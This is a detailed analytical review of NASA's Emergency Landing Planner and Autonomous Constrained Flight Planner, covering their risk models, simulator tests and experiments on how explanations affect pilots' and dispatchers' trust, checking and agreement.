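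The planner's ranking can be right even if all the numbers behind it are wrong, but only if the errors affect every option about equally, which they might not. If the penalty per mile is too high, the planner will rank nearby airports too high, and if the weather penalty is too high, it will send damaged aircraft on detours that are too long.

Near the airport, other factors come into play:

P(approach) = P(leg) × P(ceiling) × P(visibility)

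The ceiling term depends on the decision altitude, the height at which a pilot who still can't see the runway must abandon the landing. If the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above that height, the term is 1 and has no effect. The term falls steadily to 0 as the cloud base drops to the decision altitude. The visibility term also falls steadily, from 1 at three miles to 0 at half a mile, so one mile of visibility gives 0.2.

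For the landing itself, Lachter and colleagues list five terms:

P(runway) = P(length) × P(width) × P(surface) × P(speed) × P(crosswind)

As a rule of thumb, an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed at touchdown. A damaged aircraft that has to land at 200 knots therefore needs about 8,000 feet in still air, but only 6,800 feet into a 30-knot headwind. On a wet or icy surface, it could need up to twice as much runway. If the runway is too short, the length term is the available length divided by the required length.

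Finally, the planner converts these chances into expected deaths. For most of the flight, it multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people on board. On the approach, it also counts the people living in a tenth of a square mile below. With 150 people on board and 5,000 residents per square mile, it counts a crash on the approach as 650 deaths. Approaching over a city therefore adds little to the expected deaths when the aircraft handles well and the weather is good, but much more when either is bad. Poor fire and medical services at the airport raise the expected deaths from a bad landing.

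Multiplying separate terms makes the calculation fast but can leave out the way risks interact. For example, a strong crosswind is much more dangerous to an aircraft with a damaged rudder, so a crosswind term that ignores the damage will understate the danger.

### The 2010 test

In 2010 the group tested the planner in a full-motion simulator representing airliners such as the Boeing 757 and 767. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, reports the results. Five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots each flew 16 scenarios over two days. One to three minutes into each run, the experimenters simulated damage to the left wing, the horizontal stabilizer or the vertical stabilizer. The crew then had to choose a runway and, unless time ran short, fly to it. The weather was either a mild overcast or thunderstorms with low cloud.

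Each time, the crew had one of three aids. The simplest listed nearby airports by runway length. An intermediate version ranked runways with the risk model but ignored weather along the way and did not draw a route. The third, the full ELP, showed its options on the small screens that pilots normally use to enter a flight plan. Each entry gave the airport, runway, runway length, distance and bearing, with two-letter codes for the main risks, such as CE for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum. When a pilot selected an entry, its route appeared on the navigation display as a dashed line, and another keypress made it the active route.

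In mild weather, the full planner had no measurable advantage over the simpler aids. Crews usually had a large airport with a long runway nearby and could find it by themselves. In bad weather, they had to check one airport after another for acceptable conditions, and the planner generally helped them decide faster. In a few especially hard cases, crews took more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid and four to five minutes with the ELP.

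The group had expected the planner to help more when the damage was severe, but found no such pattern. They thought this was because the adaptive controller stabilized the aircraft so well that pilots had time to look around. That seems likely, so the test provides little evidence about how much the planner would help in a damaged aircraft without such a controller.

Evidence that the decisions were also better is weaker. Lachter and colleagues summarize decision quality as "somewhat better in adverse weather", but the original report gives no figure for this. It also found that the routes the planner drew did not significantly improve the speed or quality of decisions.

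Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the planner had ranked low. Visibility was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong wind 70 degrees off the runway's direction, and almost all of these crews crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed successfully. In this case, the risk model's priorities were better than the pilots' instincts. Its two-letter codes were evidently not enough to dissuade them from choosing the long runway, although the experiment can't show whether a fuller explanation would have worked.

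Five crews flew 16 runs each, for a total of 80, so they could not test all 108 possible combinations of scenario and aid. Crews also learned the terrain and the types of damage as they went along, and on the second afternoon some were tired enough to crash in easy scenarios. Meuleau and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call many of their results anecdotal. The time savings in bad weather are believable, especially since there is an obvious reason for them, but their exact size is uncertain.

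The pilots were enthusiastic about the ELP and preferred it even in mild weather, where it had not improved their performance, because it reduced their work and drew a route guaranteed to clear the terrain. Those benefits are real, but the result also shows that how much pilots like a planner is a poor guide to whether it improves their choices.

The test also showed that the model needed heavier penalties for crosswinds when the rudder was damaged and for high touchdown speeds, which can burst tyres. The model also left out rough ground near the approach path, which pilots took into account. The group said that if it could repeat the experiment, it would first correct the model using results from pilots flying many approaches with different damage and weather, and then test whether the planner helped people decide.

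### From damaged aircraft to ordinary diversions

Several pilots wanted the planner in the aircraft they already flew, to help with cargo fires, loss of fuel and medical emergencies. But certifying new cockpit equipment is slow and expensive, and Meuleau and colleagues did not know how to verify that the planner would always give the best recommendation. That uncertainty could expose a manufacturer to lawsuits. One alternative was to run the software on the ground and send its recommendations to the cockpit over an existing datalink. The dispatch centre would then know about the emergency and could help.

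NASA's work on reduced crews needed such a tool, so the group moved the ELP to its ground station for the third reduced-crew experiment. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) report in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* that this version used the same risk inputs as the cockpit version. Pilots indicated that they understood its top choice in 73% of trials, though some of that understanding may have come from their own experience. One pilot complained that the planner had not explained why it passed over the closest airport.

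The ELP's purpose was also too narrow for an airline dispatcher's needs. Its designers treated convenience to the airline and its passengers as purely secondary, which makes sense when a wing is damaged. But if the weather radar fails or a storm closes the destination, several airports may be almost equally safe, and a model of expected deaths is little help in choosing among them.

The ACFP, which the group developed from the ELP between 2013 and 2017, therefore handles many aircraft over a much wider area. It also adds medical care, maintenance, passenger facilities and connections to the criteria. Its other criteria are close to those pilots use. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, of the German Aerospace Centre, list distance, fuel on arrival and stopping margin among the criteria pilots use to compare diversion airports. An operator can also set constraints, such as a minimum runway length,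 and ask the planner to evaluate the current route or a proposed change to it.

Those factors don't share a natural unit. An airline could convert extra fuel and missed connections into money, but it would be harder to express the value of a closer hospital in gallons of fuel. The ACFP weights the factors according to the situation. Brandt and colleagues explain that it evaluates each factor separately, and the evaluations are "then aggregated to produce an overall score". The group's papers do not give the formula.

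This omission is significant because the formula determines what the weights mean. If the planner simply adds up weighted scores, an airport with excellent passenger facilities could make up for a somewhat riskier landing. If it first rejects every airport above some level of risk, good facilities can't make up for a risk above that level. The display had a row for risk but no slider for it. Its five sliders were for fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. An operator therefore couldn't lower the weight on risk directly, but raising the other weights might have had the same effect.

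### Features for each principle

After users complained that they couldn't tell what the ACFP was prioritizing, the group added several features to the ground station. Brandt and colleagues link each feature to a principle.

For transparency, the researchers added a table with a column for each recommended airport and a row for each factor. Pilots had found the planner's raw scores misleading, so the researchers replaced most of them with values in ordinary units, such as nautical miles, or with plain-English categories.

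Brandt and colleagues don't say which numbers misled people, but a display from another study shows how it could have happened. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested three levels of explanation, and one of their displays gave a 55% chance of completing an approach and landing. The other 45% was the chance of breaking off the landing and going around, which is a routine manoeuvre. A pilot who took it for the chance of a crash would refuse a sensible airport. The change in what failure means is also odd given the planner's history. In the 2009 model, failure meant loss of life, and the designers intended to keep the numbers off the screen.

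A window on the map gave more details about a recommended airport, including its weather broadcast, runway information, a rating of the route and short statements of the planner's reasoning. David Smith, who led the ELP project, explains how the software produces these statements in Bercher and Höller's *Interview with David E. Smith*. The software assesses the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing separately, then names the factors that contribute most to the risk. The most helpful statements gave both a rating and its cause, for example that the approach had a moderate chance of success because the cloud ceiling was near the minimum. The planner could give the same kind of explanation for a route the user had drawn or changed.

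These explanations describe the actual calculation, but the group's definition of transparency also includes the automation's confidence. None of the features that Brandt and colleagues describe shows how confident the planner was in its data or its ranking. The chance of landing successfully doesn't measure that confidence, because the planner could calculate a 95% chance from a weather report that is an hour out of date.

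To support two-way communication, the group displayed the weights as sliders. An operator who disagreed with the planner's priorities could move the sliders, rerun the query and see whether the ranking changed. In the five-step conversation that Lachter and colleagues proposed, the sliders let the human and the automation exchange weights, and the constraints on runway length and distance let the human rule out options.

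In the interview, Smith justifies this by noting that users often have preferences they haven't told the software about, either because it can't accept them or because they only discover them when they see a plan they dislike. A slider helps with preferences the programmers foresaw. Lachter and colleagues admit that operators could suggest alternatives only to a limited extent, so the sliders allow much less discussion than a dispatcher could have with a captain.

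The operator directed the automation by choosing from 13 plays written for scripted events. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, list events such as a fire in the lavatory, an overheated windshield, an open cargo door and a passenger who needs medical attention. Selecting a play started the ACFP with weights suited to the event and opened a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The operator's choice of play identified the type of problem, so the planner didn't have to infer it.

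These plays were fairly simple. Lachter and colleagues later said that they needed branching logic, so that the steps could change with events, and more flexible roles for the human and the automation. Participants also didn't always understand what a play was meant to achieve. This was a serious weakness, because plays were supposed to establish a shared goal and because the choice of play set the weights. An operator who accepted the preset weights was accepting a judgement that someone at NASA had made in advance, such as how much a closer hospital should count in a medical emergency.

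To test these features, the group also ran the ground station without them. The stripped-down version still had plays and still ranked airports, but it had no factor table or sliders, and a paper checklist replaced the electronic one. The two accounts differ on what the map window showed. According to Brandt and colleagues, it gave the planner's reasoning in both versions, while Strybel and colleagues show only the weather broadcast in the stripped-down version. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the comparison understates the effect of transparency, because operators saw some of the planner's reasoning even in the baseline.

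### Cheyenne or Denver?

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the features with a medical emergency on a flight near Denver. When the operator selects the medical-emergency play, the planner gives extra weight to arrival time and to the distance between each airport and a trauma centre. It recommends Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the airport is three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver's airport is closer to the aircraft but further from a trauma centre.

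Without the table, an operator who knew that Denver was closer and was a big city with plenty of hospitals might well think this was a mistake and override the planner. The table shows the reason in a single row, so the operator can consider whether it is a good one.

An operator who decides that landing quickly matters more can adjust the sliders to reflect that. The real formula is unpublished, so the table below uses a simple weighted average of three factors, and all of its numbers are invented. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

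| Factor | Cheyenne's score | Denver's score | Weight in the play | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Arrival time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Total with the play's weights** | **0.75** | **0.65** | | |
| **Total after the change** | **0.66** | **0.74** | | |

With the play's weights, Cheyenne beats Denver by 0.75 to 0.65. After the operator moves the sliders, Denver leads by 0.74 to 0.66. With these scores, the ranking changes when the weight on medical care falls below one third. An operator who moves the slider a little and sees no change learns that the recommendation doesn't depend on a fine judgement about priorities. If a tiny movement changes the ranking, the two airports are nearly tied, and the operator can reasonably choose between them on other grounds.

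The example also shows a problem with the sliders. Distance and arrival time largely measure the same thing, so an operator who raises both may accidentally count closeness twice. The patient needs the shortest total time to treatment. If Cheyenne adds five minutes in the air but saves twelve in the ambulance, it is the better choice, and choosing it requires no weights. A row for estimated minutes to hospital would have been more useful than separate rows that the operator has to combine.

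The sliders also don't help when the dispatcher has relevant information that the planner lacks. Suppose the trauma centre in Cheyenne has just stopped accepting patients. The dispatcher could lower the weight on medical care until Denver ranked first, but medical care would then count for less at every airport when only one hospital is unavailable, which would make the planner worse at comparing the remaining airports. It would be more sensible to ignore the ranking and send the flight to Denver.

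## Experiments that varied only how much the planner explained

In two experiments, the displays differed only in how much the planner explained its recommendations. Airline pilots saw the recommendations with no explanation, with a probability of landing successfully, or with that probability and the reasons behind it. These experiments come closer to isolating the effect of explanations than tests of the full set of teaming features, which gave operators explanations, sliders and plays together. NVH Human Systems Integration, a California company, ran both experiments with NASA Ames and the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

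### A test on slides

*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes the simpler experiment, which used the ELP, the planner's original version. Lyons, Ho and others published a shorter account in *Ergonomics in Design* in 2016. Ten captains and two first officers worked through six diversions around Denver on PowerPoint slides with clickable buttons, with no flying and no time limit. The slides gave the reason for each diversion and listed five runways from the planner. The researchers shuffled the runways instead of ranking them as the planner usually did, so that pilots would rank them themselves.

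For each runway, pilots could open a page with the weather report, runway length, type of approach, distance, airport facilities and a map of the route. In the control condition, pilots had only this information. In the "value" condition, the page also gave the probability of completing the approach and landing on the first attempt. In the "logic" condition, pilots could also see separate ratings for the route, the approach and the runway, each with a reason. For example, a runway might be "unacceptable" because the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing. Each pilot did two diversions in each condition, and the researchers varied the order.

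After each pair, the pilots rated seven statements about trust from 1 to 7, such as whether they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future. Trust was lowest without an explanation and highest with the reasons. The effect of explanation was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 4.92, p < .05), meaning that differences at least this large would have a probability below 5% if explanation had no effect. When the researchers compared the conditions two at a time, only control (no explanation) and logic (the probability and the reasons) differed significantly. Showing the probability and the reasons together therefore raised trust, but the experiment did not establish that the probability alone raised it, or that adding the reasons raised it further.

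All twelve pilots preferred the version that gave reasons. One reported that "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". The explanations did not significantly affect workload or the pilots' confidence in their choices, which was high throughout. All twelve had taken part in earlier NASA studies, so they may have been more receptive to NASA's software than other pilots would be.

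Pilots' answers when asked whether the ELP "was transparent" did not differ significantly between conditions, which is awkward for an experiment about transparency. Ho and colleagues think they should have waited to ask until pilots had seen all three versions and could compare them, and they may be right. Pilots who rated the planner as more transparent also trusted it more (r = .48), but this is weak evidence that transparency produced the trust, because people who like a tool often rate it highly on everything.

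The pilots also rated how safe each runway was, and their ratings matched the planner's better when they had the reasons. However, the worksheet listed the range of percentages for each rating (76% to 89% was "good", for instance), so pilots who could see the planner's percentage could copy its rating. The closer match therefore may not mean that they understood the planner better. Agreement was still lower than the researchers expected, partly because some pilots judged whether they personally could fly the route.

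### Verifying, exploring and agreeing

Trust ratings record pilots' opinions, but a designer also needs to know what pilots do with a recommendation. In NASA's third reduced-crew experiment, Dao and colleagues asked thirty-five pilots after each run how many other airports or runways they had considered before accepting the planner's first choice. Over 80% had considered at least one, and 43% of those had considered only one. Dao and colleagues interpret this as a reasonable amount of trust, since many pilots didn't look far, but also as possible evidence of calibrated trust, since few accepted the first choice without looking at anything else. Because the result fits both interpretations, it does little to show which is right. The pilots' final decisions couldn't show how much they trusted the planner either, because the experiment's script required them to take its first choice.

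The pilots found the planner useful, and on 60% of runs they agreed or strongly agreed that it made the emergency easier to handle. But several asked for better explanations, and one had "no clue why the recommendations were picked".

Sadler and colleagues used computer logs to distinguish three pilot actions. Pilots *verified* a recommendation when they opened the recommended airport's weather broadcast or approach chart, which showed the information behind the planner's advice. They *explored* when they asked the planner to evaluate a different airport or opened that airport's weather broadcast. They *agreed* when they sent the aircraft to the recommended runway.

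These behaviours do not always occur together. One pilot might verify that the weather in Cheyenne is as good as the planner calculated, explore Denver anyway because it is closer, and then agree to Cheyenne. Another might agree without opening anything. Counting accepted recommendations would not distinguish between the two pilots, although only the first would have noticed an out-of-date weather report.

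### Six aircraft to land

Sadler and colleagues tested the ELP's successor, the ACFP, on part of NASA's simulated ground station. They report on twelve airline pilots, who all had experience of real diversions and all but one of whom had flown more than 10,000 hours. Each pilot worked through six scenarios over Colorado and neighbouring states and had to find runways for six aircraft under time pressure in each one, for a total of 432 diversions.

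For each aircraft, a window on the map showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The "baseline" condition showed only this information. The "value" condition added the probability of completing the approach and landing on the first attempt, and the "logic" condition added statements about the route, approach or landing that explained the recommendation. In all three conditions, pilots could open menus to find the data the planner had used. Each pilot did two scenarios in a row with each display, and the researchers used all six possible display orders.

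The researchers also varied the risk. In each scenario, three aircraft had a recommended runway with a probability of success between 0.8 and 1. For the other three, the best runway had a probability of only 0.4 to 0.65. Failure meant a go-around, not a crash.

Pilots answered the same seven trust questions after each display. Trust was again lowest with no explanation and highest with reasons, and the effect was significant (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < .05). The result from the slides is more credible because it was repeated in a more realistic and hurried task. Neither experiment showed a significant difference in trust between the probability alone and the probability with reasons.

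The logs show a larger change in how often pilots checked the planner's recommendations. The table gives the percentage that they verified or explored. The last column gives a single range for the conditions with and without reasons because their results were very similar.

| Behaviour | Risk | No explanation | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the recommendation | Low | 62% | 28–34% |
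| Verified the recommendation | High | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports | Low | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored other airports | High | 73% | 76–78% |

Explanation significantly reduced verifying (p = .015). It also halved exploring for low-risk aircraft (p = .018), but pilots explored for about three-quarters of the high-risk aircraft regardless of which display they had.

Without an explanation, pilots checked high-risk and low-risk recommendations about equally often. They could have looked up the crosswind, the cloud ceiling and the other factors that made some landings risky, but apparently this information did not lead them to treat those aircraft differently. Once they could see the probability, they concentrated on exploring the aircraft with poor options, which is a sensible use of limited time if the probabilities are right.

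Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the planner's estimate of a high risk but not its claim to have found the best runway. They suggest that a low probability of success made pilots feel they had to look for something better. A simple calculation supports this. If a runway has a 95% chance of success, an alternative can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points, so looking further is hardly worth the time. At 55%, an alternative could add up to 45 points, so even a pilot who slightly doubts the planner's ranking has good reason to look.

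The content of the explanations may also have contributed. They described the recommended runway, but a pilot who wanted to know why the planner had not recommended another airport had to request an evaluation of it, which the logs counted as exploring. Some of this exploring may therefore have been pilots looking for reasons the explanations left out. In a later interview, one pilot proposed a method for choosing airports that was effectively the one the planner already used. NASA's later factor table let operators compare the recommended airport with others directly.

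The effort of checking also matters. Pilots' most common request was for fewer menus, and many wanted the weather broadcasts always displayed and the charts to appear with the recommendation. If verifying had taken one glance instead of several clicks, pilots might have verified more often with every display. Two experts who tried the scenarios before the experiment also asked for a way to change each factor's weight, which the later ground station provided with sliders.

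### Agreement did not clearly rise

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots' acceptance of recommendations increased with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > .10). They also write that pilots verified more when risk was high, but that difference (49% against 43%) was not significant either.

Pilots agreed with most recommendations in every condition (73–95%). That left little room for an explanation to increase agreement, and with so few pilots the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only risk significantly affected agreement (p = .046). Pilots agreed with 79–95% of low-risk recommendations and 73–86% of high-risk ones. Sadler and colleagues describe this decrease correctly in their discussion section, but in one passage of the results they write that agreement increased with risk.

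The number of pilots who accepted every recommendation also gives little support to the abstract. For low-risk aircraft, five of the twelve did so without an explanation, eight with the probability and seven with the reasons as well. For high-risk aircraft, the numbers were five, six and two. Two pilots are too few to conclude much from, but if the reasons had any effect for high-risk aircraft, they may have made pilots *less* willing to accept every recommendation. This needn't be a fault in the display, because a pilot who learns that the main risk is a strong crosswind can decide that a different risk would be preferable, which isn't possible with a percentage alone.

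### Twelve pilots or thirteen?

*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the trust ratings from the same experiment but reports thirteen pilots. Neither paper explains why the numbers of pilots differ.

The reported figures conflict on whether there were twelve or thirteen pilots. Lyons and colleagues adjusted their analysis for the order in which pilots saw the displays. With that adjustment, the "22" in F(2,22) corresponds to thirteen pilots; without it, the number would be twelve. Their F(5,7) result also fits thirteen pilots divided among six orders. But both papers report that 66.7% of the pilots were captains, which is possible with twelve pilots and impossible with thirteen.

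The most likely explanation is that thirteen pilots took part and Sadler and colleagues left one out, so that exactly two remained for each order. Lyons and colleagues write that each order had "at least two". Neither paper confirms this explanation, but if it is right, the trust result that Sadler and colleagues quote comes from thirteen pilots and their results on checking come from twelve. One pilot probably makes little difference to the large changes in checking, but could matter for a borderline result such as the effect of risk on agreement.

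The order in which pilots used the displays may matter more. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots trusted the display without explanations less if they had already used one with them. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from pilots' disappointment at losing the explanations. A dispatcher who had never had explanations might be less bothered by their absence.

### A probability or a reason?

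Sadler and colleagues describe their display as a practical version of the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues introduced the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness and has the three levels that Shively later used: what the system is doing (Level 1), why (Level 2) and what to expect next (Level 3).

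On the ground station, the map and aircraft list provided Level 1 information, the stated reasons provided Level 2, and the probability of a successful landing provided Level 3.

A designer can add the levels out of order. Sadler and colleagues explain that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and that reading the reasons could delay the decision. Their experiment also added the reasons last. The baseline display had Level 1, the value display added Level 3, and the logic display added Level 2.

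The results on checking fit what one might expect of hurried operators based on the model. When pilots had six aircraft to land, seeing the probability was enough to change how often they verified and explored, and also seeing the reasons made almost no further difference. The reasons may still be useful. The pilots who used the slides had as much time as they wanted, and all of them preferred to have the reasons. Reasons may also improve decisions without changing how many menus a pilot opens, for example by directing attention to the crosswind instead of the cloud ceiling, but neither experiment measured this effect.

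Neither experiment tested reasons without the probability, so reasons alone might have had much the same effect as the probability did. This matters for NASA's later design, which replaced most of the planner's scores with words and ordinary units. A category such as "good" could show a busy operator where to look just as well as "85%", and pilots might misread it less. But the experiment with six aircraft tested the percentage, so its results may not apply to a display that uses words.

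These experiments tested only one direction of transparency. According to Sadler and colleagues, Lyons also includes what the automation shows about its knowledge of the person, such as their goals and preferences. The planner could explain an approach to Cheyenne but could not show whether it had correctly identified what the pilot wanted.

### Advice that was always right

The main weakness of the experiment with six aircraft is that the recommended runway was always the best one according to the planner's own algorithm. By that standard, a pilot who accepted all 36 recommendations without opening any menus would have performed perfectly. When explanations led pilots to verify less, the logs would be the same whether the pilots were saving time because they had good grounds to trust the planner or had become complacent because a precise percentage looked authoritative.

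Suppose two pilots each accept 95% of good recommendations, but one accepts 20% of bad recommendations and the other accepts 90%. Only the first pilot's trust is fairly well calibrated, but an experiment that includes no bad recommendations can't reveal the difference. The results from Sadler and colleagues support only the conclusion that showing the probability changes how people rely on automation. Sadler and colleagues go further, treating more trust, less checking and more agreement as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on it.

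Which option counts as "best" also depends on the planner's rough risk model. Sadler and colleagues did not compare the planner's choices with an independent judgement of where each aircraft should have landed. Some pilots may have had a sound reason to reject a recommendation, such as better services for their airline elsewhere. Pilots named those services as one of their main considerations in an emergency.

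The experiment on slides provides a little evidence about flawed advice. In three of its six diversions, the planner had all the relevant facts because the problem was bad weather or a closed airport. In the other three, the planner lacked information that the pilots had about a sick passenger, a shattered windshield, or the loss of both cabin pressurization systems. It still ranked runways by how safely the aircraft could reach them and land, without taking these problems into account.

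Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking of the five runways with the planner's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| | No explanation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Overall, the pilots followed the planner much less closely when it lacked a relevant fact (0.26 against 0.67, p < .01), which shows that they did not simply copy its order. The 0.42 is less encouraging, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been "too convincing" and led pilots to agree when they should have disagreed.

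The researchers also combined all the pilots' rankings for each scenario into one ranking and measured how closely individual pilots matched it. For the three diversions where the planner lacked a fact, the correlation was 0.72 without an explanation, 0.65 with the probability and 0.48 with the reasons. So pilots who were given the reasons agreed more with the planner and less with their colleagues.

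This is only weak evidence of overtrust. Each figure in the table is based on about a dozen rankings, and differences as large as those in the bottom row would arise by chance about half the time. The pilots also disagreed about how much the extra facts should count, which would lower their agreement even if the planner had no influence. A pilot who departed from the combined ranking wasn't necessarily wrong, because that ranking is not an expert answer.

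The test was also fairly easy. During training, the researchers told pilots that the planner had no information about passengers' condition or airport resources. Pilots therefore knew where its advice might fall short, and they learned about the sick passenger directly from the slides. A hidden error, such as a wrong runway length in the database, would be much harder to catch.

### Planned bad advice and apologies

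The group did plan an experiment with bad recommendations. In February 2017, *Understanding Human Autonomy Teaming Through Applications* (Aponso, 2017) listed a study of "trust repair" among NASA's current and planned work for the year. That May, *Human Autonomy Teaming* (Shively, 2017) reported that the study was under way and described its design.

Twenty-four participants would each work through five scenarios of six aircraft. The planner would be set up to give a poor recommendation for the sixth aircraft in scenarios 2 and 4, then apologize at the start of the next scenario. For one group of twelve, the apology would give only the cause of the error, which corresponds to Level 2 of the SAT model. For the other twelve, it would add that the problem was now fixed and the planner would do better, which corresponds to Level 3. Each participant would see two apologies, one giving a miscalculation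 by the planner as the cause and the other an out-of-date weather broadcast. The researchers would measure trust, workload, decision time and whether participants accepted the recommendation.

No results from this study appear to have been published, although its design could have helped to separate well-placed trust from complacency. The poor recommendation at the end of scenario 4 would have been the most informative part. By then, every participant would have seen one error and one apology, but only half would have read a promise that the problem was fixed. If that half had accepted the second poor recommendation more often than the other half, the promise would have restored their trust but made them less vigilant.

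## The ground-station simulation with and without the teaming features

In 2016 NASA combined the explanations, sliders and checklists in its simulated ground station, and six people did the same job with and without them. Brandt and colleagues collected the participants' opinions, which were very favourable. Strybel and colleagues, most of them at California State University, Long Beach, measured workload, how long each flight-plan change took and where participants looked, with mixed results. Participants preferred the teaming version for its efficiency, but they took about 60% longer to change a flight plan with it.

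### Thirty aircraft and six diversions

Four of the six participants were dispatchers, with a median of 11 years in the job, and two were working airline pilots with more than 10,000 flying hours each. One at a time, they trained for about three and a half hours and then ran two 50-minute scenarios, one in the teaming condition and one in the baseline condition. The researchers varied which condition came first.

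The operator monitored up to 30 aircraft, all similar to Boeing 737-800s, over the western half of the United States. Each had a single pilot on board, and members of the research team played the pilots. As in the previous experiment, the operator could not fly the aircraft, and software checked for problems. It marked urgent problems in red, less urgent ones in amber and advisories in green, and showed whether the operator or somebody else was expected to act.

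About six events per scenario called for a diversion. The causes included a failed weather radar, bad weather at the destination, and fires in the lavatory or the main wheel well. The operator learned of the problem from an alert or a radio call, talked to the pilot and called the matching play. Once they agreed on an airport, the operator sent the route to the aircraft and the pilot asked air traffic control to approve it.

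### Two versions of the ground station

The baseline was already an advanced workstation, and it kept much of what the group had built over the previous experiments.

| | Teaming condition | Baseline condition |
|---|---|---|
| List of aircraft with alerts | Yes | Yes |
| Plays | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked list of airports | Yes | Yes |
| Weather broadcast for the recommended airport | Yes | Yes |
| Table of factors for each airport | Yes | No |
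| Factor weights on adjustable sliders | Yes | No |
| Checklist | Electronic, with tasks for operator and automation | Paper |
| Statements of the planner's reasoning | Yes | Accounts differ |

The last row shows the conflict described earlier between the two papers over the map window. Brandt and colleagues say twice, in a caption and in their description of the procedure, that the window with the reasoning appeared in both conditions, so the statement is unlikely to be a mistake.

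Operators called plays in both conditions, so the checklists were the only difference in operator direction between the two versions. The simulation therefore mostly tested transparency and two-way communication.

### What the six participants thought

After both runs, participants rated their preference from 1 (the baseline) to 9 (the teaming version). The average was 8.5, and if the answers were whole numbers, the reported spread fits only three 8s and three 9s. Participants also preferred the teaming version for keeping up with important issues, situation awareness and integrating information (8.67 each), and for efficiency and reducing workload (8.33 each).

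Six people are enough to establish a preference this strong. If each had been equally likely to prefer either version, the chance of all six agreeing would have been 1 in 32. Bias is a bigger worry than sample size, because each participant spent a day with the people who had built the software and could easily tell which version was new. The scale also measures only the direction and strength of a preference. The 8.33 for workload means that participants firmly preferred the teaming version in that respect, but the difference in workload could have been small.

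The questionnaires after each run are more informative because participants rated the version they had just used, also on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Question | Teaming | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence that the planner's recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| The planner's recommendations were acceptable overall | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
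| Would rely on the planner in a very hard, hurried task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |
| Would rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |

All five differences favour the teaming version, but only the first is statistically significant. That difference was also consistent from person to person. If the answers were whole numbers, the reported statistics imply that at least five of the six people became more confident and none became less confident.

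Whether the operators' extra confidence was an improvement depends on how good their diversions were. The same software ranked the airports in both conditions, and its advice was no better with the table unless an operator moved a slider. As in the experiments on explanation, the ratings can't show whether that confidence was justified.

In answering the two questions about reliance, participants were lukewarm about accepting a recommendation without hesitation, but in both conditions they agreed that they would rely on the planner if a task were very hard and time were short. Presumably they meant that they would have little alternative. That is realistic, but it means that people would rely on the planner most when they had the least time to notice a mistake.

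All six participants said they would like a tool like this for real flights (average rating 8.00). They were still reluctant to let it make the decision, and one said it "needs some TLC to be trusted". Four agreed that its recommendations were generally what they would have recommended, but opinions on this varied widely (average 5.83, standard deviation 2.56).

Participants' comments suggest that the factor table fixed the problem that had prompted it. In the previous experiment, a participant could not tell what the planner was prioritizing. In this simulation, one participant called the table wonderful and said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why". Another liked seeing how the computer's decision differed from their own.

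### Lower workload, slower decisions

During each run, participants rated their workload about every eight minutes, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Lachter and colleagues report averages of 1.7 in the teaming condition and 2.3 in the baseline condition (p = .07). The difference may well be real, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Given the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a negligible increase in workload with the teaming features to a reduction of about 1.3 points.

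Both averages are low for a job with six diversions in 50 minutes, perhaps partly because of when the ratings were taken. Each change of flight plan took one to two minutes, so the changes would take up perhaps 6 to 10 minutes of a run, and most of the ratings probably came between them. Ratings at the busiest moments would have been a better test of software meant for emergencies.

Strybel and colleagues also timed events that had a clear start and finish and used cameras on the displays to record where the operator was looking. Their averages are based on about three flight-plan changes per run.

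| Seconds per flight-plan change | Teaming | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 101.2 | 63.7 | .026 |
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 | .009 |
| Looking at the map display | 38.0 | 20.7 | .10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | .06 |

Operators took 37.5 seconds longer in the teaming condition. They spent 26 more seconds on the planner, 17 more on the map, and about 6 fewer on everything else. An increase is to be expected, since the teaming features gave them more to read and adjust. Adjusting the sliders accounted for only part of the extra time. When operators left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 in the baseline, although that difference was not significant (p = .08).

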